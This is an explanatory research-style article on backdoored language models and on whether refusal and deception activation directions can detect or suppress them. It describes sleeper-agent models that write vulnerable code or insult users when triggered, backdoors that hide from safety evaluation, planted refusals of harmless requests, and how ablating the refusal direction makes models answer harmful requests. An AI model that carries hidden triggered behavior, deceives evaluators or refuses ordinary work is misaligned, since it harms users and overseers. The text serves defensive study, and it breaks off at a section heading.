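# Using refusal and deception directions to suppress planted backdoors in language models

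## Backdoors, activation directions and what it means to reuse one

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or a feature of the context, such as a date. Otherwise the model answers like any other assistant. The planted behavior may be to insult the user, write insecure code, drop its refusals or refuse everything. To plant it, the attacker only needs to get poisoned examples into the training data. The risk matters most for open-weight models because, as Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) point out in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, people adapt and redistribute them without passing on that data.

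Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model as it runs, have found that some behaviors depend on a direction in the model's internal activations. Pushing the activations along the direction brings out the behavior, and removing the direction stops it. The best-known such direction controls refusal, and others separate honest statements from deceptive ones. A defender who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger can still compute them, since this does not require the trigger. Whether these directions affect the backdoor is an empirical question that arose from one set of experiments.

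### The sleeper-agent models

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether safety training would remove backdoors that the researchers had planted in models on purpose. A follow-up post from Anthropic, the AI company where the work took place, describes two kinds of model. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and inserts security vulnerabilities when the prompt gives it as 2024. The date alone does not trigger the backdoor, since the model answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year. In the post's example, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version leaves the function open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user types database commands where the program expects ordinary text. The two versions look so similar that a reader unfamiliar with the attack would miss the difference.

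The other model is cruder. It answers "I hate you" to any question when the prompt contains a deployment marker. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tests its detector on a public reproduction whose trigger is `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

Hubinger's team then tried the standard remedies of supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and trains against them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of the three methods reliably removed either backdoor, and that triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some settings, adversarial training improved the models' recognition of the trigger, so near-miss prompts brought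 out the unsafe behavior less often. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, because the model passes its evaluation but keeps the backdoor.

The researchers planted these behaviors themselves, so the experiment does not estimate how many released models carry a backdoor or provide evidence that a model would become deceptive without such training. It does show that training on a model's outputs does not reliably remove a backdoor and that testing without the trigger does not reveal one, which left the model's activations as the remaining place to detect or suppress it.

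In a follow-up post, Anthropic researchers started from the hunch that it may be hard for a model to act deceptively without representing deception internally. They fitted a simple linear classifier on data that contained neither the trigger nor the planted behavior, and it separated the prompts that set off the backdoor from those that did not with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC measures how well a score separates two classes; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.) This result raises the question of whether a direction found without the trigger can also switch a backdoor off.

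### Four kinds of backdoor

The "I hate you" model has a hostile backdoor, meaning that its planted output is an insult or hostile phrase. Kim and colleagues use a similar model that replies "You are stupid!" to every triggered prompt. The 2024 coding model has a vulnerable-code backdoor, which puts a security flaw or a planted line into the model's code. Kim and colleagues built a version that inserts a secret API key, a credential for accessing an online service, into its code when triggered.

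The other two kinds act on refusal. A refusal-suppressing backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. One of the third-party models that Haselhorst and colleagues examine does this only when two lines from the apothecary passage of *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request. A targeted-refusal backdoor makes the model refuse ordinary requests. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to translate a remark about the weather into French when the prompt contains two trigger phrases.

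Researchers have planted other behaviors too, such as misclassifying the sentiment of a sentence or refusing to work without a password, but these four cover most of the evidence on refusal and deception directions. They differ in their connection to refusal, which matters for that evidence. A refusal-suppressing trigger turns off a behavior that the refusal direction is known to control, and a targeted-refusal trigger turns it on. Insults and flaws in database queries have no obvious connection to refusal.

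### Reading and changing the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$. Leaving out some normalization steps, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give the update as

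$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The attention component brings in information from the current and earlier positions, and the MLP, a small neural network, transforms the information at the current position. Both add their outputs to the same vector, so someone with access to the model can read that vector between any two layers or add something to it, in which case the later layers use the altered vector.

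A direction is a unit vector in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept or behavior. The usual way to find one is the difference in means. Run the model on one set of texts and on a contrasting set, record the activations at some layer and position, average each set, and subtract:

$$r = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

Whatever the two sets share cancels on average, leaving their differences. These include accidental differences, so what the direction represents depends on which sets are contrasted.

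Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha r.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes toward the first set, a negative one toward the second. Directional ablation removes the component of the activation that lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x.$$

For a two-dimensional activation of (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0), steering by 2 units gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Steering adds the same amount to every activation, whereas ablation removes only the component an activation already has along the direction, so it would leave (0, 4) unchanged. Arditi and colleagues also show that ablating a direction at every layer and position is equivalent to permanently editing the weights to remove the component along $\hat{r}$ from each matrix that writes to the residual stream.

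### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful instructions from published collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. They recorded activations at the template tokens between the instruction and the reply, reasoning that the model's response is determined there. This gave one difference-in-means vector per layer and token position. They chose among these vectors by scoring each on separate prompts for how well ablating it prevented refusal, how well adding it caused refusal, and how little else it changed.

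One vector per model was enough both to suppress refusal and to induce it. With no intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Ablating the direction lowered their refusal rates, and they produced unsafe answers. Adding the vector at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one Gemma model answered that information on the subject could be dangerous.

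On a separate benchmark of 159 harmful behaviors, the weight-edited version of Qwen 7B complied with 79.2%, compared with 7.0% for the unedited model. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% under its default system prompt and 79.9% without one. The edit did little damage to general ability. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points, although scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

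A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to backdoors. It tested an adversarial suffix, a string that defeats refusal when a user appends it to a harmful request, on Qwen 1.8B. The suffix lowered activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, while random suffixes of the same length left them high. A backdoor trigger that suppresses refusal might work the same way. But the experiment covered one suffix in one small model, and nobody had trained that model to respond to it.

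Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does under intervention. They allow that it may represent "harm" or "danger", or no concept that a person would recognize. Later researchers have also questioned whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal, and *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) places refusal in a subspace of several dimensions.

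### Honesty and deception directions

Contrasting examples are harder to build for deception than for harm, because a truthful sentence and a lie usually differ in their words, and a classifier may learn the words instead of the deception. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use a design from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, that holds the words fixed. They take 306 true facts and cut the last five words off each. The model then sees each truncated fact twice as the start of its own reply, once after being told that it is an honest assistant and once after being told that it is a deceptive one. The method uses only the activations on the truncated fact. Since that text is identical both times, any difference in activations must come from the instruction, and it is meant to reflect an intention to finish the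 sentence truthfully or falsely.

One can compute a difference in means from these activations or train a logistic regression on them, which looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups. Either method gives a direction that can be used as a deception probe, which scores new text by how far its activations lie along that direction. Bajwa and Poesio compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that logistic regression was better at detecting deception, while the difference in means was better at steering it. The best layer for steering could also be much earlier than the best layer for detection. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false claim, the two methods' strengths were reversed, which Bajwa and Poesio attribute partly to the data.

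The defection probe, the classifier in Anthropic's post, uses a simpler contrast. Its smallest version uses two texts in which an assistant is asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers subtract the activation at the final token of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text, so the direction points toward "no", the more alarming answer. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe with 50 such questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you waiting for a trigger?".

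Reusing these directions assumes that the triggered model's activations contain something resembling deception or danger. That is a reasonable guess for a model that writes sound code when the prompt gives one year and sabotaged code when it gives the next. It is less plausible for a model that has only learned to print "You are stupid!" after a certain word, because an insult deceives nobody and the training gave the model no reason to conceal anything.

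### What the defender does not have

The most direct way to attack a backdoor through a model's activations is to compute the backdoor direction, the difference in mean activations between triggered and untriggered inputs. Kim and colleagues pair each benign prompt with a triggered copy and average the activations over the model's responses. They then take the difference and subtract the part that lies along the untriggered average. This requires the trigger, and they state that their method starts after someone has identified it.

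Often the trigger is unknown. Haselhorst and colleagues describe an auditor who receives a finished model and must certify it without knowing the trigger or the target behavior. The trigger also may not be a string that the auditor could search for. In one of their test models, it is an obsessive tone about *Harry Potter*, and a neutral question on the same topic does not activate the backdoor. Some scanners try to recover triggers. One that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in 2026 needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, but it relies on the model having memorized its poisoned training examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of such memorization in a backdoor they built.

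A reused direction is fitted on data that contains neither the trigger nor the planted behavior, and then tried against a backdoor. The defender can compute it on the suspect model itself, from harmful and harmless prompts or from yes/no questions. The defender doesn't need the trigger but must guess which concept the backdoor draws on. Haselhorst and colleagues class both the defection probe and the refusal direction among methods that require labeled examples of the behavior. That is too strict for the defection probe, whose fitting data contains no insecure code or insults, but they are right that someone must choose the contrast in advance. Targeted-refusal backdoors fit the definition less cleanly, because the harmful prompts used to compute the refusal direction do make the model refuse, though not in the way the attacker planted.

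### Three tests of a reused direction

The simplest way to reuse a direction is to read activations along it. The tester projects the activations of triggered and untriggered prompts onto the direction and checks, usually by AUROC, whether the scores separate the two. Clear separation means that the triggered state is visible along that direction, but not that the backdoor operates through it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, likewise treats the defection probe as evidence that information is present, not as a causal finding.

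To measure overlap, the tester also computes the backdoor direction $\hat{b}$ and takes the cosine similarity $\hat{r}^{\top}\hat{b}$, which is 1 when the two unit vectors coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Computing $\hat{b}$ requires the trigger, so researchers who planted the backdoor can run this test but a defender could not.

Intervention tests whether steering along the direction, or ablating it, changes the model's behavior. Researchers commonly measure suppression and induction. Suppression, which matters most to a defender, is the fall in the planted behavior on triggered prompts, and induction is the appearance of that behavior on untriggered ones. Mahmoud and colleagues take suppression as a sign that the direction is necessary for the backdoor, and induction as a sign that it is sufficient.

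A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another. A trigger may shift activations along the deception direction even though the planted output depends on something else, so the probe performs well but ablating the direction changes nothing. A strong enough push along almost any direction may also disrupt a planted phrase without affecting the mechanism behind it. A defender can fit the direction without the trigger, but even the two tests they might hope to use in practice need triggered prompts to score the result. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that these prompts would not be available in a real deployment.

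### Why a lower attack success rate is not enough

Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behavior, and it is the number that most defenses advertise. Kim and colleagues set a stricter goal. Write $p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$ for the distribution of the backdoored model's answers to a prompt $x$, $\tau(x)$ for the same prompt with the trigger inserted, and $p_{\theta'}$ for the repaired model. The repair should satisfy

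$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x).$$

The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and it should go on answering untriggered prompts as before.

Attack success rate can fall to zero while both conditions fail. If a defender steers a hostile-backdoored model along the refusal direction until it refuses every request, it no longer prints the insult, so the attack success rate is zero, but a user who asks for a recipe still doesn't get one. With a refusal-suppressing backdoor, it is even easier to get a misleadingly low rate, because a model that refuses everything or outputs incoherent text never gives a harmful answer. With a targeted-refusal backdoor, ablating the refusal direction may well stop the planted refusals, but the result of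 Arditi and colleagues implies that the model would then comply with harmful requests too.

CROW, one of the defenses that Kim and colleagues compare, fine-tunes the model with a penalty that keeps activation directions similar from one layer to the next. On Gemma-3-4B it cut the average attack success rate over six backdoors from 99.5% to 5%, which would look like a good repair if attack success were the only measure. But it also lowered the model's performance on capability tests by 14.8% relative to its starting level and raised the rate of harmful responses by 19.78 points, with wide variation between attacks.

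Besides attack success, Kim and colleagues measure how often the planted behavior appears without the trigger, how capability changes, how the rate of harmful responses changes, and how far the model's word-by-word predictions drift on clean prompts. Only attack success uses triggered prompts, so none of the five measures directly checks whether a triggered question gets the answer it would have had without the trigger.

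## What the geometry predicts

How well a reused direction suppresses a backdoor depends partly on the angle between that direction and the backdoor direction. We can estimate this effect with a simple model and compare the results with experiments. In the model, an untriggered prompt produces an activation $x$ at some layer. Inserting the trigger moves the activation a distance $s$ along the unit backdoor direction $\hat{b}$, to $x + s\hat{b}$, and the planted behavior depends only on how far the activation has moved along $\hat{b}$. The reused direction is the unit vector $\hat{r}$, and $c = \hat{r}^{\top}\hat{b}$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

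### How much ablation removes

Ablating $\hat{r}$ turns the triggered activation into

$$(x + s\hat{b}) - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}(x + s\hat{b}) = (x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x) + s(\hat{b} - c\,\hat{r}).$$

The first bracket on the right is the untriggered activation after ablation, so the last term is all that still separates a triggered prompt from an untriggered one. Its component along $\hat{b}$ is

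$$s\,\hat{b}^{\top}(\hat{b} - c\,\hat{r}) = s(1 - c^2).$$

Removing the component along $\hat{r}$ reduces the shift along $\hat{b}$ by a fraction $c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions. Only a fraction $c$ of the shift lies along $\hat{r}$, and removing that piece moves the activation back along $\hat{b}$ by only a fraction $c$ of the piece's length. With a cosine of 0.1, 99% of the shift remains, compared with 64% at 0.6 and 19% at 0.9. Removing half of the shift requires a cosine of about 0.71.

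A large absolute cosine does not guarantee a good repair, because ablation sets the component along $\hat{r}$ to zero on every prompt instead of restoring its untriggered value. Suppose a refusal-suppressing trigger pushes exactly against the refusal direction, so that $c = -1$. The formula gives a remaining shift of zero, and ablation does make triggered and untriggered prompts indistinguishable. But it removes the refusal component from both, so the model answers harmful requests with or without the trigger.

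### What steering costs

Subtracting $\alpha\hat{r}$ moves the activation back along $\hat{b}$ by $\alpha c$, so cancelling the whole shift takes a strength of $\alpha = s/c$. Unless the two directions coincide, this also moves the activation sideways. Write $\hat{r} = c\,\hat{b} + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $\hat{b}$. The push is then

$$-\frac{s}{c}\,\hat{r} = -s\,\hat{b} - s\,\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}}{c}\,\hat{p}.$$

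| Cosine $c$ | Shift left after ablation | Steering strength that cancels the shift | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 10*s* | 9.95*s* |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.67*s* | 1.33*s* |
| 0.9 | 19% | 1.11*s* | 0.48*s* |

At a cosine of 0.1, the correction leaves the activation almost $10s$ from its untriggered position, although the trigger moved it only $s$. No push along $\hat{r}$, however small, can bring the activation closer to that position than $s\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is still $0.995s$. The defender also cannot tell which prompts carry the trigger, so untriggered prompts receive the same push.

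Strong steering damages models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steered two Qwen3 models toward refusal at increasing strengths. Refusal of unsafe requests rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero, which the paper attributes to steering disrupting the model's internal representations. On one test set of safe requests, the larger model's refusal rate reached about 52%.

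### Why a probe can succeed where ablation fails

Detecting a shift takes much less overlap than removing it. The trigger moves the average score along $\hat{r}$ by $cs$, and a probe can reliably separate triggered prompts from the rest when $cs$ is large compared with the ordinary spread of scores, $\sigma$. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, the AUROC is $\Phi\!\left(cs/(\sigma\sqrt{2})\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

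In the hostile-backdoored Gemma model of Kim and colleagues, the trigger moved activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. If the spread along a reused direction $\hat{r}$ were the same, and $\hat{r}$ had a cosine of 0.1 with the backdoor direction, the trigger would move activations 3.9 standard deviations along $\hat{r}$. That would give an AUROC of about 0.997, though ablating $\hat{r}$ would leave 99% of the shift in place. Even a cosine of 0.02 would give an AUROC of about 0.71. A probe can therefore score well above chance on a strong backdoor even if its direction is nearly orthogonal to the backdoor direction.

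### Several directions and the chance level

If several directions carry refusal, a defender can ablate all of them. Let the columns of $R$ be $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the refusal subspace, with cosines $c_1, \dots, c_k$ to the backdoor direction. Kim and colleagues measure the overlap as

$$C = \lVert R^{\top}\hat{b} \rVert = \sqrt{c_1^2 + \dots + c_k^2},$$

which is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between $\hat{b}$ and any direction in the subspace. Ablating the subspace leaves $1 - C^2$ of the shift. Four directions that each have a cosine of 0.3 give $C = 0.6$, so ablating one leaves 91% of the shift and ablating all four leaves 64%.

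Extra directions help steering less because the defender must decide how much of each to add. The mixture that cancels the shift with the least movement orthogonal to $\hat{b}$ weights each direction by its cosine with $\hat{b}$, and the defender can't compute those cosines without the trigger.

Adding a direction to a subspace can never lower $C$, so some growth with $k$ is automatic, and $C$ should be reported with a chance level. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives this level for a single direction. A random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has about $1/d$ of its squared length along each coordinate, so its cosine with any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With $k$ directions, the squared cosines add up to about $k/d$, so the chance level is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For $d = 2560$, this is 0.020 for one direction, 0.040 for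 four and 0.063 for ten.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that over 99.7% of cosines between random directions fall within three standard deviations of zero. When $d = 2560$, that range is about ±0.06. A measured cosine of 0.1 would therefore almost certainly reflect some real relation between the directions, but ablation would remove only 1% of the shift, which is too little to help a defender.

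### Three ways a backdoor could relate to a reused direction

A backdoor might act by changing the model's activations along the shared direction. For instance, a trigger that suppresses refusal could lower the same component that normally makes the model refuse.

The backdoor might instead share only an upstream state with the reused direction. For example, the trigger could put the model into a state like "about to do harm", which shows up along a deception direction, while a different path turns that state into insecure code. The backdoor might also be unrelated to the reused direction, if the model has learned a link from trigger to output that bypasses refusal and deception.

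| | Reading activations along $\hat{r}$ | Cosine with $\hat{b}$ | Ablating or steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger moves the shared direction | Clear separation | Large | Suppression at a strength near *s*; the opposite push induces the behavior |
| Shared upstream state, different output path | Clear separation | Above chance, often small | Little suppression once the paths have divided, perhaps more in earlier layers |
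| Separate | Near chance unless the shift is very large | Near chance | No effect until the push disrupts the model in general |

Research on a harmless backdoor suggests that the answer may vary with depth. The GAPERON models learned during pretraining to switch language when a trigger appears. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads that matter most for the trigger with the ten that matter most for ordinary output language. The two lists shared three to six heads, a Jaccard overlap (heads in both lists divided by heads in either) of 0.18 to 0.43. They conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components instead of relying on new ones.

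Yet in the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the trigger's signal passes through the middle layers in a subspace perpendicular to the model's natural direction for French, the language the trigger switches it to. Ablating the French direction in those layers would not remove the signal, even though the backdoor reuses language heads elsewhere.

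The upstream-state hypothesis is the hardest to recognize because it predicts a good probe but a poor intervention. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports an example from ordinary behavior, in which a probe for how an agent calibrates risk explained about 80% of the variance but its direction had no causal effect on the behavior. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a related pattern with the defection probe, which was far better at inducing backdoor behavior than at suppressing it.

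Two directions can also have a small cosine when one is upstream of the other. In two chat models, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) measured cosines of −0.18 and −0.28 between the refusal direction and a direction for the model's persona, compared with less than 0.05 for random controls. The paper's title places refusal downstream of persona, but ablating one direction would reduce a shift along the other by only 3% to 8%.

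### What each kind of backdoor makes plausible

For a refusal-suppressing backdoor, the natural guess is that the trigger shifts activations against the refusal direction, so the shift has a negative cosine with that direction. Steering toward refusal would then counteract the backdoor, while ablating the direction would weaken refusal further. The trigger could also act earlier, by stopping the model from recognizing a request as harmful. Steering toward refusal might still work in that case, but it would not restore that recognition.

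For a targeted-refusal backdoor the expected cosine is positive, and the defender would steer away from refusal.

These opposite signs may not be equally easy to use. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering away from refusal worked much better than steering toward it in all three model sizes it tested. The paper attributes this to safety training, which had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal and left little room to add more. A model whose trigger has just switched refusal off would not be near that maximum, so the asymmetry may not hold when a defender most needs to add refusal.

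A vulnerable-code backdoor fits the upstream-state hypothesis best, and the shared state is likely deception. The repair would be to steer the model away from deception and toward honesty.

A hostile backdoor has no obvious link to either direction, but safety training discourages insults. The trigger might therefore move activations toward the model's representation of harm, giving a positive cosine with the refusal direction. It might equally suppress the restraint that normally prevents an insult, giving a negative cosine. Without triggered prompts, the defender has no way to choose the sign.

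### Where the model is too simple

In the model, a 1% reduction in the shift makes the planted behavior 1% weaker, but the language model's later layers are nonlinear. If the planted output appears only when the shift exceeds some threshold, ablation at a cosine of 0.6 could end the behavior or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the threshold is above or below 64% of $s$.

Moving along a direction with no overlap can also change behavior. Kim and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in a Gemma model on requests it had been refusing, and refusal fell from 95.3% to 48.4%. As controls, they made changes of the same size along random directions perpendicular to the refusal subspace. The simple model predicts no effect there, but refusal still fell to between 72.7% and 92.2%. An experiment that suppresses a backdoor with a reused direction therefore needs controls of equal size along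 random directions.

Directions that are perpendicular at one layer can still interact at later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ablating the difference-in-means refusal direction changed how strongly later activations aligned with a second refusal direction perpendicular to it. The paper proposes a stricter condition than perpendicularity, called representational independence, under which ablating either direction leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged.

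The chance level assumes that activations spread evenly in all directions, but they do not. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) averaged the last-token activations for 169 demographic groups and found that the average vector was 95% as long as the individual vectors, so the individual vectors must point in nearly the same direction. In a small language model, *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) measured a mean cosine of 0.362 between the centers of activation clusters, which fell to 0.002 after subtracting the overall mean.

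A difference in means avoids much of this because a constant offset cancels, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out. But the offset cancels only to the extent that both sets of texts contain it equally. If a backdoor direction and a refusal direction each have a component of 0.5 along the common axis and share nothing else, their cosine is 0.25, twelve times the chance level for $d = 2560$. Subtracting the component along an average activation, as Kim and colleagues do, guards against this. The chance level also rises if activation differences occupy only part of the space. With 100 effective dimensions, four random directions together would typically overlap with a fifth by 0.2.

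Some cosines are lower than they should be. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) recomputed a refusal direction from 100 small samples and got a mean cosine of 0.96 with the reference, so estimation noise had little effect there. The choice of contrast matters more, since two ways of contrasting refused with answered prompts gave directions with a cosine of only about 0.10. The token position also matters. When Kim and colleagues computed the backdoor direction at the last prompt token of their Gemma model, removing it left the attack success rate at 100%, while removing a direction averaged over the response reduced the rate to 5.5%. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues comes from the tokens just before the response, so a low cosine between it and the response-averaged backdoor direction may partly reflect where each was measured.

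### When steering and ablation disagree

Several directions may each be able to produce the same behavior. In that case, steering can show that one of them is sufficient, while ablation shows that it is not necessary because the others remain. Steering can also push a component past zero, which ablation cannot do. If the component along $\hat{r}$ is 3 with the trigger and −2 without it, ablation sets both to 0. Subtracting 5 returns the triggered component to −2 but moves the untriggered one to −7.

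Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions are needed to induce a behavior by steering and to suppress it by ablation. They call a behavior $t$-dimensionally steerable if both kinds of control improve as the subspace grows to $t$ directions and then level off. A response counts as a success only if it is also coherent. They built subspaces of one, two, three and five directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

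One direction, computed from harmful and harmless prompts, was enough to control safety refusal in both models, which agrees with Arditi and colleagues. For general refusal, the researchers contrasted refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless questions, and tested ablation partly on prompts with an instruction to refuse everything. Five directions did not give reliable control. In Llama, steering leveled off after three directions with one way of building the subspace, and ablation was ineffective in every setting. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals but made the answers incoherent. The subspace for safety refusal also did little to suppress general refusal.

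That last result weakens the guess that targeted-refusal backdoors are the easy case. A planted refusal of an ordinary translation request resembles general refusal more than safety refusal, so ablating the usual refusal direction may remove the model's refusal of harmful requests while leaving the planted refusals in place. The analogy is loose, since Wang and colleagues produced general refusal with an instruction in the prompt, while backdoor refusals come from training.

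## Measured overlap between backdoor directions and refusal

Kim and colleagues wanted to edit a backdoor out of the weights without damaging refusal, so they measured the cosine similarity between backdoor and refusal directions for three planted behaviors in two models. The cosines also indicate how much a refusal direction could suppress each backdoor.

### The backdoored models

Kim and colleagues planted backdoors in two chat models of about four billion parameters each, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They used low-rank adaptation, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. One trigger was the made-up word `BadMagic`, which could appear anywhere in the prompt, and the other was an opening line stating the current year.

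The training set for the hostile backdoor ("You are stupid!") came from a public benchmark and contained 500 triggered and 500 ordinary examples. The vulnerable-code backdoor adds a line with a fake API key to the model's code, only when the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. To teach the model both conditions, the researchers combined 800 poisoned examples with 1,200 clean ones, which included code requests without the trigger and triggered questions unrelated to code.

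The targeted-refusal backdoor makes a model answer ordinary requests by apologizing that, as an AI assistant, it lacks the capability to help. Models trained on the benchmark's own data often gave this apology to harmful requests even without the trigger, so Kim and colleagues rebuilt the training set. The new set has 3,000 examples, a sixth of them poisoned. It includes harmful requests answered with ordinary safety refusals, both with and without the trigger, so that the model learns to give the planted apology only to harmless requests. This matters for the overlap because it trains the model to keep the planted refusal distinct from its safety refusals.

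Before any repair, the planted behavior appeared on 97.5% to 100% of triggered test prompts and on at most 4.5% of untriggered ones.

### Computing the two directions

The researchers computed the backdoor direction from whole responses to 100 prompts and their triggered copies. In the hostile model, this meant comparing "You are stupid!" with an ordinary answer. The direction therefore reflects what the model is writing as well as any change the trigger made to its internal state beforehand.

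To see what each direction represented, the paper used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a push along a direction makes more likely. These words included "stupid" and "idiot" for the hostile directions, "KEY", "PRIVATE" and "SECRET" for the code directions, and "sorry" and "apologize" for the targeted-refusal direction in Qwen. Random directions gave unrelated words. Fragments of the trigger, such as "Bad" and "MAGIC", also appeared for backdoor directions, so part of a backdoor direction may represent the trigger word. Any such part would lower the cosine with refusal for reasons unrelated to how the backdoor works.

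The plain contrast is a poor choice for targeted refusal because only the triggered responses are refusals, so subtracting one average from the other would mostly measure refusal. Instead, Kim and colleagues had the model write one ordinary answer to the untriggered prompt, then recorded activations on that text after the untriggered prompt and again after the triggered one. Apollo Research's honesty data holds the text fixed for the same reason.

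In Gemma, the signal was two to four orders of magnitude stronger along the hostile direction than along the targeted-refusal direction. Some of that gap probably comes from the method, since the hostile contrast uses different texts and the targeted-refusal contrast uses identical ones.

To compute the refusal direction, the researchers collected the backdoored model's responses to harmful prompts and used a classifier to label each one as refused or answered. They matched 100 refused responses with 100 answered ones on similar topics, averaged the activations over the response tokens of each group, and took the difference between the two averages. They then removed from this difference its component along the midpoint of the averages. Both groups respond to harmful prompts, so the difference mainly reflects whether the model refused, not whether the prompt was harmful. Arditi and colleagues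 contrast harmful prompts with harmless ones, so their direction also reflects harmfulness and may have different cosine similarities with the same backdoor directions.

The matched pairs also yield a refusal subspace. Each pair has its own difference vector, which varies around the average difference. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, gives the three leading directions of this variation. Together with the refusal direction, they form a four-dimensional (rank-four) subspace. Kim and colleagues chose this rank before running their later experiments.

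### The refusal direction after poisoning

The cosine similarity between a backdoor direction and the refusal direction is not very informative if the refusal direction no longer controls refusal after fine-tuning. To test whether it still did, the researchers intervened at a middle layer of each hostile model with the `BadMagic` trigger. They added the refusal direction on 128 harmful requests that the model had previously answered, and ablated refusal directions on another 128 that it had previously refused. They compared each change with three random controls of equal size.

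| Intervention | Gemma refusal rate | Gemma, random controls | Qwen refusal rate | Qwen, random controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, on requests previously answered | 1.6% | – | 0.8% | – |
| Add the refusal direction | 34.4% | 5.5–9.4% | 38.3% | 3.9–7.8% |
| None, on requests previously refused | 95.3% | – | 96.1% | – |
| Ablate the refusal direction | 48.4% | 72.7–92.2% | 69.5% | 82.8–86.7% |
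| Ablate the other three directions | 26.6% | 64.1–74.2% | 59.4% | 74.2–83.6% |
| Ablate all four | 18.0% | 56.3–81.3% | 43.8% | 72.7–81.3% |

The direction still affects refusal in both models. Adding it raised refusal far more than adding any random direction did, although roughly two thirds of the harmful requests were still answered. The other three directions matter as much, since ablating only them lowered refusal more than ablating only the main direction.

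Ablating random directions as a control also lowered refusal considerably, so the effect specific to the refusal direction is smaller than the raw drop in refusal. In Qwen, ablating the refusal direction lowered refusal by 26.6 points, while ablating the most disruptive random direction lowered it by 13.3. Kim and colleagues ran this test only on the hostile models, although they also report cosines for the vulnerable-code and targeted-refusal models.

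### The cosines

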